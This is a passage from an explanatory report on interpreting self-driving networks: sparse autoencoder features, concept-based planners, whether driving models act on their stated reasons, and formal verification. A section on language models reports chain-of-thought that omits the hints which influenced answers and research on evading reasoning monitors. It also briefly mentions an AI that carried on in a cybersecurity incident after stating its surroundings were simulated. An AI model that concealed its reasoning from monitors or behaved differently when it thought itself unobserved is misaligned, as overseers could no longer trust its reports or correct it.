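A combination here means that the effect of one input depends on another, as when a red light makes more difference to a moving car than to a stationary one. The image thus played some part in about a third of the variation, which shows that the model does use its camera. The other two-thirds came from inputs unrelated to the view. The exact shares depend on the histories the team chose, since a faster car would have contrasted more with a stationary one.

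To see which features responded to particular objects, the team used image-editing software to turn green lights red and to add stop signs or pedestrians, leaving the other inputs unchanged. In one example, changing a light from green to red strongly affected a few features, and the planned trajectory changed from driving on to a full stop. The edits sometimes failed. One added an oddly placed stop sign and deleted some parked cars.

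Gagvani and colleagues then amplified the most responsive features one at a time and measured the braking. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. A feature's response to red lights is therefore a poor guide to whether amplifying it will make the car brake.

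Individual features could be more dependable. The best braking feature increased braking in all 64 scenes where the team amplified it, even though it belonged to the group they had labelled fast straight driving. For path curvature, only 40.3% of features had an effect when amplified that matched the direction of their usual association. The team attributes this to curvature being numerically more sensitive than the other measures.

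The team also used the features to correct the model's choice among its 50 trajectories, which reduced the average displacement error by 3.44%. When they gave the same correction network the uninterpretable raw layer activity instead, the error still fell by 2.74%. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on interpretable features. All these tests were open-loop, so the team could not observe how their interventions would affect a longer drive.

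### Finding and repairing faults

Motzkus and Bernhard applied the method to two existing driving models, GTRS and iPAD. GTRS predicts a separate score for each requirement of a good trajectory, such as avoiding collisions, making progress and obeying traffic lights. This made it possible to ask which features influenced which score. They replaced a feature's value with its average over the dataset and measured how much the score f changed:

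influence of feature i = average of |f(z) − f(z with zᵢ at its average)|

One group of features was active when there was a car ahead. As expected, these features influenced the collision scores, and did so more strongly when Motzkus and Bernhard evaluated trajectories that would probably have hit the car. But one of the features also influenced the score for obeying traffic lights. The researchers' explanation is that a car close in front often means a queue at a junction, so the model had learned to treat it as a sign of traffic lights. This is shortcut learning, which they detected by examining the network rather than through a crash. If their explanation is right, the model may judge traffic lights less reliably when the lane ahead is empty.

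In iPAD, removing the rear camera's image did not change any feature's activity. Motzkus and Bernhard concluded that the model did not need this camera to do well on its training data, and they suspect the same of other models trained on NAVSIM. They suggest leaving the camera out or changing the training so that the model has to use it. An engineer could also have found this fault without an SAE by blanking the camera and comparing the planned trajectories, as Li and colleagues did with VAD.

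They also tried to repair GTRS without retraining it. One feature had a negative influence on several scores, and two others were closely correlated with it. Switching off all three raised the overall score from 0.496 to 0.593. This score is an extended version of NAVSIM's and runs from 0 to 1. The score for staying on the drivable area rose from 0.75 to 0.88, and the score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 0.92 to 0.97. The progress score fell from 0.64 to 0.54 because the model now selected moderate trajectories over risky ones that covered more ground.

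This is a large improvement for a very simple change, but part of it only recovered what was lost when inserting the SAE lowered the score from the original model's 0.524. The choice of SAE also mattered a good deal. The repair used one with 256 features, while one with 1,024 features raised the score to 0.552 with nothing switched off. Motzkus and Bernhard preferred the smaller one because the larger ones spread information about speed and direction over more features and were more likely to memorise individual scenes. They also chose the three features for their effects on the scores and not for what they represented, so although the repair worked, it is weak evidence that anyone understood the fault.

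They write that a complete dictionary, with a clear meaning for every feature, is generally not feasible. Even a feature with a good label may respond to other things, because the label comes from a limited set of scenes. For example, a "car ahead" feature might also respond to a picture of a car on the back of a lorry. If the reference data contains no such lorry, looking up the scenes in which the feature is most active won't reveal this. Gerstenecker and colleagues' walls with a road printed on them pose the same problem. A label therefore provides little assurance about situations missing from the data, which are the main worry in an open domain.

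### How good are the labels?

In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in three driving world models, which both predict how a scene will develop and plan the car's actions. Software marked the positions of cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights in 300 camera images. For each kind of object, the team picked the best-matching feature and tested whether it was active in the right part of new images. They scored each feature from 0 to 1, with both missed areas and false alarms lowering the score.

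With the larger of two training sets, the standard SAE averaged 0.24. The team's own method, which groups related directions into blocks and takes neighbouring parts of the image into account, reached 0.35. It did much better on roads, at 0.67, than on smaller things. The SAEs that rebuilt a model's activity most accurately did not always have the features that best matched the scene, even though SAEs are trained to rebuild activity accurately.

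Tao and colleagues then edited one of the models in two scenes where its plan led to a simulated collision with a truck. In one they added activity to a block associated with the rear of cars, and in the other they removed a block associated with roads. Both edits prevented the collision in all three random runs. However, the edits were large, at about ten times the layer's original activity in one scene and two and a half times in the other. The team had also found them by searching on these same two scenes, and each run covered a single four-second plan. The experiment shows that the blocks can affect driving, but not that such edits would reliably prevent collisions in other scenes.

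### Models that are interpretable by design

Researchers use SAEs and heat maps to try to explain networks that are already trained. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that this is the wrong approach when the stakes are high. She reasoned that an explanation that matched the black box in every case would amount to the black box itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and users cannot tell which. She wanted people to use models whose actual steps they can follow, such as a short list of rules.

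Rudin disputed the common objection that interpretable models are less accurate. She argued that underspecification helps, because if many different models fit the data about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple enough to understand. In one of her examples, a few rules based on age and criminal history predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used by American courts.

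Camera images are harder to work with than data such as a person's age, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin pointed to image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but these identify birds, which is a far more limited task than driving. Bojarski and colleagues' objection also still applies, since a readable system is useful only if it can drive.

Evidence from path planning gives Rudin's position more support. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, tested a readable, rule-based planner and a learned one in a simulator. Each caused 25 at-fault collisions, and a system that combined them caused 16. But planners of this kind start from a list of objects that other software has already detected, so the result doesn't show whether people can follow how a network interprets a camera image.

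One compromise is to make a network pass its information through named concepts before it makes a decision. In March 2026, MIT News reported on a technique from Antonio De Santis and colleagues that converts trained image-recognition models into networks of this kind. Engineers at Motional and researchers at MIT have used a similar idea in a car. Eoin Kenny and colleagues described this work in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, published in Nature in September 2026.

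The Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, sits in the middle of an existing planner. It converts the planner's internal summary of the scene into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", which the last part of the planner must use to choose a trajectory. The car displays these concepts as it drives. According to the MIT News article *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the team trained CW-Net on 130 million scenes labelled with concepts and designed it to copy the original planner's decisions. Tomov, one of the paper's authors, reports that its driving performance differed by less than 1% from that of leading planners.

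CW-Net proved useful in two incidents during testing. In one, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed that the cone was the cause. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone, and CW-Net's display indicated a stopped vehicle ahead, although there was none. In the other, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, which gave the driver a false sense of security. The display showed that the planner was not taking the cyclist into account. Its planned trajectory would have caused a collision, and a separate emergency braking system had stopped the car. The driver then became more careful around the cyclist. In a larger online study with recorded scenes from Las Vegas, CW-Net's explanations also made non-experts significantly better at predicting what the car would do.

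The team used an experimental planner with known gaps, so it may have made more mistakes than a finished product would. Kenny calls the explanations "causally faithful" because the planner has to act on the concepts. The explanations therefore show how concepts lead to a trajectory, but the concepts can still be wrong, as the phantom vehicle demonstrates. They also leave out anything the planner has no concept for. When an automated car meets a taped-off crime scene, as one did in Harlesden, this kind of display can only show the closest concept it already has.

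### How far can these methods go?

Interpretability researchers disagreed in 2025 about how much to expect from their field. In March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests to a language model, and it scaled back its work on them. A linear probe is a much simpler tool, a weighted sum of a layer's activity that researchers train on labelled examples to detect one concept. A month later, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set the far more ambitious target of having interpretability reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

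*Position* (2026), a paper on what governments can expect from safety testing, describes a "pragmatic turn" in the field. It cites several studies in which SAEs did worse than linear probes on practical tasks, one in which they did worse than random baselines, and another in which amplifying features had fragile effects. It also cites researchers who disagree, arguing that access to a model's internals is starting to make it feasible to detect hidden objectives and open sabotage.

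The benchmark *Pando* (2026) tests whether access to a model's internals makes its decisions easier to predict. An AI agent sees ten examples of the model's decisions, with or without the output of one interpretability method, and has to predict the model's decisions on new inputs. Access to the internals helped only when the method isolated the features that mattered for the decision, which most methods failed to do even in a deliberately favourable setting. In a car, for example, a method might show that the network has detected a cyclist without helping anyone predict whether it will brake.

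*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., November 2026) surveys interpretability research and distinguishes six schools of thought. "Ambitious" researchers still aim for a complete account of how a network works, while "pragmatic" ones judge a method by whether it helps with a particular safety task. Barez and colleagues are unsure whether current methods are adequate for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. They want to use evidence from internals and behavioural tests together, and they list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability.

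Their list of known problems with SAEs includes features that are never active, several copies of the same feature, and features that change when researchers repeat the training with another random seed. Gagvani and colleagues trained their SAEs with a single seed, so it is unclear whether the same four groups would appear with another. Few people have been able to check such results on driving models. When Tao and colleagues compared their work with three earlier studies in November 2026, they could confirm that only Gagvani and colleagues had released their code and their trained SAEs.

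## When a driving model states its reasons, did it act on them?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) seems to offer an easier way to question a network than reading its internals. Before it plans a path, it writes a reason, for example that it will slow down for a pedestrian entering the crossing. After a crash, investigators could read that reason, but it would help them only if it had influenced the path.

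A driving model may not act on the reasons it states, because it learns to write them the same way it learns to steer, by matching examples. It can learn to produce a plausible sentence and a plausible path from the same images without using the sentence to plan the path. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason reflects what produced the output, and researchers separately test two parts of it, dependence and grounding. Dependence is whether the path would change if the reasoning were different. Grounding is whether the reasoning matches the scene and changes when the scene does.

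A driving model's stated reasoning can be grounded in the scene even if the car's path doesn't depend on it, and vice versa. Suppose a car stops at a red light and writes that it is stopping for a pedestrian. If the pedestrian is there but the car would have stopped whatever it wrote, an investigator who trusts the text will get the cause of the stop wrong. If there is no pedestrian and the car stopped because of what it wrote, the fault is more dangerous, because a false statement that the road is clear could make the car drive on.

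Developers have tended to assume that a model's driving depends on the reasons it states. *ORION* (2025), which introduced the driving VLA of that name, describes the model's paths as following its written reasoning and presents this as a sign of "surprising interpretability". *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), on an earlier version of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, criticises existing training data for explanations that are vague or mention things irrelevant to the car's behaviour. NVIDIA's team tied each explanation in its own data to one driving decision and included only the factors behind that decision. This gives the model better examples to copy, but it doesn't show that the trained model's driving depends on the reasons it writes.

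Early evidence against the assumption came from *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), which trained driving models with different kinds of information removed. Removing the written reasoning made little difference to planning scores, while removing navigation and the car's own movement lowered them sharply. This fits the earlier finding that planners can score well on nuScenes from the car's speed alone. But the study compares models with different training, so it can't show whether any one model acts on its own text.

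### Editing the reasoning

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) let four finished models write their reasoning, then replaced it with an altered version and had each model plan a path from that. They kept the images, driving history and random seed the same. One edit reversed the decision, so that "nudge left" past a truck on the right became "nudge right" past a truck on the left. Others negated the decision with a fixed template, substituted one from another scene, replaced the text with meaningless filler of the same length, or deleted it.

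Any change of wording can shift the path a little, even if the meaning stays the same. To allow for this, Manalu and colleagues also had a language model paraphrase the reasoning, and they subtracted the movement that the paraphrase caused:

effect of an edit = D(path after edit, original path) − D(path after paraphrase, original path)

D is the average displacement error (ADE) between two paths planned by the same model, so it measures how much the path changes rather than driving error. As an invented example, if a reversed decision moved a path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moved it by 0.3 metres, the effect of the reversed meaning would be 0.6 metres.

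Reversing the decision actually moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 0.639 metres. For comparison, the researchers also blanked the model's cameras, which moved its path by 3.28 metres. Reversing the decision therefore had about 19% of the effect of removing the images. The table gives the average effects in metres on two collections of recorded drives, DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV.

| Model and data | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision negated | Decision reversed | Cameras blanked |
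|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.196 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | 0.107 | −0.018 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.037 | 0.261 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.101 | 0.483 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.600 | 0.639 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Reversing the decision in the text affected ORION no more than a paraphrase did. Alpamayo R1 reacted strongly to a reversed decision but only weakly to the two other changes of meaning. Alpamayo 1.5 was the only model that reacted strongly to all three.

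But deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text changed its planned path barely more than paraphrasing the text did. The images and the car's recent movement were apparently enough to produce much the same plan. Text that contradicts the scene can change this model's path, but in ordinary driving, where text and images mostly agree, the text may have little effect.

The 19% figure is also hard to interpret because blanking the cameras removes the whole road from view, whereas changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" should move the path by only a metre or two, even in a model that follows its text exactly. It would be fairer to compare the change with the distance between the original path and the one the edited text calls for, and 0.639 metres might be a large part of that distance. And because ADE doesn't measure direction, it can't distinguish a path that matches the edited text from one that merely shifted.

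### Does the reasoning track the scene?

To test grounding, Manalu and colleagues edited the images instead. They erased the object given as the cause in a model's reasoning, such as a stopped truck, from every camera view, along with its shadow and reflections. Then they had the model generate new reasoning and a new path. They prepared 157 such cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

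The new reasoning never treated the missing object as still present, but the planned path did not always change to match the reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had written that it would nudge right because a truck was blocking the left of its lane. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but it planned almost the same path as before. Manalu and colleagues do not report how common such mismatches are.

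An explanation grounded in the scene should at least stop mentioning a truck that has gone. A good explanation also has to identify which of the visible things matter. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car crossing a junction on a green light, with a pedestrian waiting beside the crossing and a parked car on the right. The light affects what the car does now, the pedestrian would affect it after stepping into the road, and the parked car has no influence. The benchmark contains 7,285 questions, derived from scenes like this in nuScenes, about what the car was responding to and what would have happened if, for example, the light had been red.

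They tested ten driving VLAs and three general vision-language models on these questions. The best score was 70.6%, from the general model Cosmos-Reason-2, while random guessing would have scored 45.8%. Four of the driving models scored below chance. Some of the low scores may reflect poor formatting rather than poor reasoning, because answers that the scoring software could not read counted as wrong. Chembu and colleagues believe this is why ORION scored 0% on the multiple-choice questions.

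Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9%, which is 33.7 percentage points below Cosmos-Reason-2, the model that Chembu and colleagues treat as its starting point. Another driving model, OpenREAD, scored only 2.3 points below its own starting model. The researchers suspect that the training rewards explain the difference. NVIDIA rewarded Alpamayo for reasoning that matched its path, which may have taught it to write only the explanations that go with typical driving. OpenREAD's developers rewarded correct answers separately from good paths. Chembu and colleagues did not retrain either model to test this explanation.

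A model's score on these questions was almost unrelated to its path error, with a correlation of about −0.1. With only 13 models, the true correlation could be moderate in either direction. A correlation across models also can't show whether any one of them uses its reasoning. In a more direct test of 1,000 cases, the team described a change to the scene, such as a light turning red, and compared each model's new path with a reference path for the changed scene. ORION planned essentially the same path as before in 98.7% of these cases. The best model, WiseAD, made a meaningful change in the right direction in 48.7%, and the next best did so in 20.1%.

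Models also describe things that aren't there. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, ran ORION and two versions of Alpamayo through simple scenes in the CARLA simulator. In scenes with a pedestrian in the car's lane more than 10 metres ahead, ORION's reasoning included invented objects about 60 to 72% of the time, compared with 18 to 19% for Alpamayo 1.5. When a red light was less than 10 metres away and ORION mentioned the light, it got the colour wrong nearly half the time. Of 126 ORION explanations inspected, about one in seven contradicted itself. ORION had learned to drive in CARLA, so unfamiliar surroundings can't explain these errors.

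### Does the car go where the text says?

Another test, by Manalu and colleagues, requires no editing. They collected the scenes in which a model's reasoning committed it to moving left or right, and checked whether its planned path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path matched its reasoning in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes and in 66 of 74 scenes from PhysicalAI-AV, the data also used for Alpamayo. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo R1's in 59 of 121, no better than chance.

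This comparison probably understates agreement for Alpamayo, because it looks only at the endpoint and ignores bends in the road. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), Alpamayo's 6.4-second path is L = 96 metres long. If the road bends with a radius of R, the path ends to one side of the car's original heading by roughly

sideways shift ≈ L² / 2R

For a gentle bend with a radius of 500 metres, this comes to 96² / 1,000, or about 9 metres. A car that moved one lane (3.5 metres) to the left while following such a bend to the right would finish nearly 6 metres to the right, and the test would record a contradiction. The test can also miss a nudge around a parked truck, since the car may be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the path.

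AutoVLA's results are less open to this objection. On DriveLM, its "left" and "right" paths ended a median of 7.06 metres apart, which suggests that many were turns at junctions. For Alpamayo 1.5 the gap was 0.01 metres. This could be because the model's text did not affect its path, or because the model made small, temporary moves on roads that bend both ways. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) note in *Drive the Thoughts* that a curve can look like a lane change in raw coordinates. They judged that the path carried out the stated manoeuvre in 74 of 100 cases where Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning was sound, though 61 of the 100 involved only keeping to the lane.

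Even if a model's driving always matched its stated reasons, that would not show that the driving depended on them. AutoVLA nearly always went the way its text indicated, but negating its written decision or replacing it with one from another scene hardly changed its path. Most likely, both the text and the path follow from a driving instruction the model receives, such as "turn left". Nguyen and colleagues found something similar in ORION. They compared what each model wrote about speeding up or slowing down with what it did, and ORION's text matched its driving in 74 to 100% of cases, depending on the scene. For Alpamayo 1.5, the figure fell to 13% on the approach to a stopped car. The researchers attribute such drops to timing, because the model braked early and its text went on calling for braking after its own car had slowed to a crawl. When they replaced the text, however, Alpamayo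 1.5's driving responded more than ORION's did.

### Evidence that reasoning steers the car

Nguyen and colleagues placed a simulated car on an empty city street with a green light and replaced the reasoning of its driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, with a sentence about stopping for a stationary car in the lane. The position the model planned to reach in two seconds moved back by 0.39 metres on average. When the car followed these plans and the researchers inserted the sentence again at every step, the differences accumulated, and after 5.9 seconds the car was 20.1 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. A sentence about a clear road lengthened single plans by 0.08 metres but made no clear difference to the drive.

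On a quiet suburban street, Alpamayo 1.5 failed to reach the end in all four trials and wrote about speed bumps and animals that did not exist. When the researchers replaced this text with the sentence about a clear road, the car completed the route every time. The model's own mistaken reasoning had apparently kept the car from finishing.

The inserted text did not always override the images. Without interference, the simulated car always stopped for a real obstacle ahead. When the team kept inserting the claim that the road was clear, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in four of four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped every time for a car that filled the lane. The text seems to have overridden the images only when the obstacle was less conspicuous.

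ORION's text also affected its plans, but not through its meaning. Sentences about a pedestrian, an animal or a red light made the planned paths slightly longer, as if to speed up. One of its own explanations, from a moment when it had braked, shortened the paths by 0.44 metres on average, and the same words in random order shortened them by 0.43 metres. Filling the explanation with only the word "depicts" shortened them by 0.85 metres. The number and choice of words affected the plan in some way, but it would have been a mistake to read them as the car's reasons.

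In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), both of NVIDIA, found a link between Alpamayo R1's explanations and its paths without editing the explanations. They added camera noise, fog or a change of brightness to 1,996 recorded scenes and compared the model's output with its output for the clean images. The path moved by 4.1 metres on average in the 10,525 of 15,968 trials where the explanation stayed exactly the same, and by 21.8 metres, or 5.3 times as far, in the 5,443 where at least one word changed. By the paper's formula, these distances combine the gaps at all 64 points of a path, so they correspond to typical gaps of about half a metre and 2.7 metres at each point.

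Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the link between changed explanations and changed paths correlational, since fog may disturb the two separately. In dark images, 39% of the explanations changed although the average path error rose by only 0.05 metres. When they suppressed the explanation entirely, the average error rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres. Writing an explanation therefore seems to help Alpamayo R1 plan, but this result doesn't show that the path follows what the explanation says. They suggest using a changed explanation as a warning sign. This caught about 65% of the large changes in path, but spotting a changed explanation required a clean copy of the same images, which a car in fog does not have. The text alone gave no warning, because the model wrote that the lane was clear with the same confidence whether the images were clean or corrupted.

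### Why the studies disagree

Researchers disagree sharply about how much Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning influences its driving. Nguyen and colleagues call the influence strongly causal, while Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak. In a further experiment, Chembu and colleagues found no influence. They chose a scene in which the car was accelerating through a green light and gave the model five contradictory explanations, including an emergency stop for a red light, a left turn and a right turn. The model planned nearly identical paths for all five.

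This last experiment is the weakest evidence of the three because it used a single scene. Its result is also hard to reconcile with the other two studies, because the paths stayed the same even after the team hid the images and the car's past movement from the model, leaving the explanation as its main source of information. A fault in inserting the text would produce the same result as a model that ignores the text. Nguyen and Manalu and their colleagues therefore first reinserted each model's own text by the same method, to check that the method itself was not affecting the path.

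Those two teams differ more in their conclusions than in their measurements. If a car slows steadily, the distance it falls behind grows with the square of the time. A shortfall of 0.39 metres after two seconds would become 0.39 × (6.4 / 2)², or about 4 metres, by the end of Alpamayo's 6.4-second path. Manalu and colleagues found that a reversed decision moved the end of the path 2.1 metres further than a paraphrase did. The two studies used different edits and scenes, but their effects are within a factor of two of each other. Effects of this size look strong compared with a control that didn't move the path at all, but weak compared with blanking the cameras.

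Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the setting. Alpamayo learned from real roads, so it may get less information from a simulator's images and rely more on the text. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues expect smaller effects on familiar images. Manalu and colleagues used real recordings in the model's usual format.

Design matters more for the contrast between models. Alpamayo's planner has direct access to both the image features and the model's internal record of the text it has written. ORION's planner works from a single compressed summary of the images and text, which doesn't have to preserve what the text means as long as the paths are good. Some models don't use the text to plan the path at all. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, describes designs that produce the text and the path in parallel from the same visual features,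 partly because generating long explanations is too slow for driving. Manalu and colleagues left OmniDrive out of their study because its planner does not use the written reasoning.

Training can strengthen the connection between a model's stated reasons and its driving. Alpamayo 1.5 has the same basic design as R1, but NVIDIA trained it further, rewarding agreement between text and path. The inserted sentence about a stationary car shortened Alpamayo 1.5's two-second plan by 0.39 metres and R1's by only 0.07 metres. Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, so the rewards may not account for the whole difference.

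A stronger connection between text and driving also has a drawback. Nguyen and colleagues point out that mistakes in the text can then affect how the car drives, as in the simulated collisions with pedestrians. ORION's false statements did less harm because their meaning had so little effect on the planner, but for the same reason they were useless as explanations.

### Training for faithfulness

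In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) first asked whether better driving brings better reasoning. They compared 200 responses from an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reinforcing those of its outputs that earn a high reward. The driving paths often improved even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The researchers concluded that rewarding good paths does not reliably improve the reasoning text.

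They then tried to reward faithfulness directly. Their own planner writes a description of the scene, a justification and a choice of manoeuvre before it produces a path. They defined five links that should hold between these parts:

- the description fits the images;
- the justification follows from the description;
- the manoeuvre follows from the justification;
- the path carries out the manoeuvre;
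- the path also fits the justification.

A response counts as consistent only if all five links hold. If each link held 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 59% of responses would be consistent.

Checking these links by hand for every response would take far too long, so the team trained a second model, Pinocchio, to estimate the probability c that a link holds. The planner's reward was then, in essence,

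reward = −ADE + log c₁ + log c₂ + log c₃ + log c₄ + log c₅

The planner's penalty is about 0.1 for a link that Pinocchio rates 90% likely to hold, and 2.3 for one it rates 10% likely. The planner can therefore increase its reward by making its text and path fit together, as long as it doesn't lose too much accuracy.

The team trained the planner on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany. When rewarded only for accurate paths, the planner was fully consistent in 43.4% of responses on the German scenes, with an average error of 4.17 metres. Pinocchio raised consistency to 61.4%, but it also raised the error by nearly 4%, to 4.32 metres. On American scenes, consistency rose from 47.4% to 64.8% and the error rose by 3%. A simpler approach, in which another AI model rewarded the planner for reasoning like that of the expert examples, achieved most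 of the consistency gain on the German scenes, reaching 57.5% with an error of 4.28 metres.

Training with Pinocchio reduces accuracy slightly, and its demonstrated safety benefit is also small. Foutter and colleagues used image-editing software to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. They then counted how often a planner recognised the hazard and responded to it for that reason. The planner trained with Pinocchio did so in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.5% for the one trained only on paths and 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, a difference of about two scenes.

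The consistency scores may also partly reflect how well the planner learned to satisfy Google's Gemini model, which both supplied the labels from which Pinocchio learned and graded the final results. This is less of a worry because, in a check on 100 examples, Gemini agreed with the majority of human judges on 87 to 95% of verdicts, depending on the link. A more fundamental limit, which Foutter and colleagues acknowledge, is that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A planner could write a flawless account and still compute its path in some other way. Testing for this would require editing the newly trained planner's text and checking whether its path changed to match.

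### What language models leave out

The tests on driving models adapt methods first developed for language models. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut a model's chain of thought short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. How often it changed varied widely by task. In the same year, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a misleading cue in a prompt could lower accuracy by up to 36% on a set of reasoning tasks, while the models' explanations omitted the cue.

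Newer models, trained to reason at length before they answer, still often leave out what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and an honest account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reinforcement learning on correct answers raised the rate at first, but it levelled off well below 100%.

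Such hints are artificial, and failures under more natural conditions seem to be rarer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether one thing was larger than another and, separately, whether the second was larger than the first. Some models answered yes to both questions and gave a plausible argument each time, much as people can justify a choice after making it. The rate was 13% for the small model GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. All these models are now old, and the rates may not apply to current ones.

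Later work has qualified these findings without overturning them. Manalu and colleagues cite warnings that a model's failure to mention a hint does not fully settle whether its written reasoning is faithful, because it may leave out one influence and still have relied on the steps it wrote down. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that programs which read a model's reasoning for signs of changed behaviour do much better when the change comes from an explicit instruction than from something more indirect. Written reasoning can still be valuable to an investigator. In the most serious of Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity incidents, Claude Mythos 5's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated are an important clue to why it carried on.

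Omissions may be harder to notice in driving. A driving model learns to explain itself from examples that give sensible reasons, such as a red light or a pedestrian. Networks have also learned shortcuts, such as slowing down because the car was already slowing down, or treating the car in front as a sign of traffic lights, but no example would give these as reasons. Editing the reasoning tests only the reasons a model has written, so it would not reveal a shortcut missing from the text.

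Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, distinguish reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer from reasoning that only justifies an answer it could have reached anyway. The written reasoning is far more informative when the model can't do the task without it, as with a long calculation. By this standard, Alpamayo 1.5's explanations are poor evidence about its ordinary driving, because deleting them left its path almost unchanged.

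## Can an automatic check catch bad decisions that no one can explain?

Mathematicians accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without knowing how Claude had found it, because a computer could check every line. If engineers could check driving decisions as strictly, it would matter much less that nobody can read a network's internals or rely on its stated reasons. Engineers can try to prove in advance how a network will behave, block any action that breaks a fixed safety rule, or run a separate program that raises an alarm when something looks wrong.

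### Proving how a network behaves

Unlike a test, formal verification covers every input in a chosen range, even if there are infinitely many. An engineer specifies the range and a condition that the network's output must meet, and a program searches the range for an input that breaks the condition. Any such input is an example of a fault. If the program can show that there is none, the condition holds for the whole range.

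The search is hard because each ReLU unit in a network either sets a negative number to zero or passes a positive one on unchanged. If each unit's behavior were fixed in advance, the network would reduce to a set of linear equations, which standard methods can solve quickly. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a method that was fast in every case would also solve a long list of other problems for which nobody has found one. Their proof uses one of these problems, 3-SAT, which asks whether a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" can all be true at once. If true is 1 and false is 0, a single ReLU can test a condition:

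y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The q's are the values of the condition's three parts, with 1 − C standing for "not C". y is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if all three are false. A network that adds up the y's for n conditions can output n only if some choice of inputs satisfies all of them. A quick way to tell whether any such network can output n would therefore also be a quick way to solve any 3-SAT problem.

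This is the worst case, and many real networks are easier to check. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, delays testing whether each unit is on or off for as long as possible. Once it had tried both options for about 10% of the units, the behaviour of the rest was often determined.

They tested Reluplex on an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a system that advises an unmanned aircraft to turn when another aircraft comes too close. It consisted of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. Because these are measured quantities, engineers could write the conditions in plain numbers. One condition required the network's score for "clear of conflict" to be no higher than 1,500 (lower scores are better) when the other aircraft was at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 km) away and much slower.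 Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in nearly 110 hours of computing and ran out of time on the other four.

It also found a real fault, an input for which one network's advice differed from what the designers intended. Another condition failed in 35 networks, but the engineers decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable and the condition was too strict. As with the Riemann proof, people still had to judge whether the right statement was being checked.

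The designers also had correct answers to compare the networks with. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that the network is a compressed copy of a table that scores every possible piece of advice at 120 million combinations of distance, speed and other variables. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. No such table exists for driving. Even for aircraft, the proofs cover only the network's advice, not whether the sensors measured the distance correctly or whether following the advice prevents a collision.

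### Why there is no formula for a pedestrian

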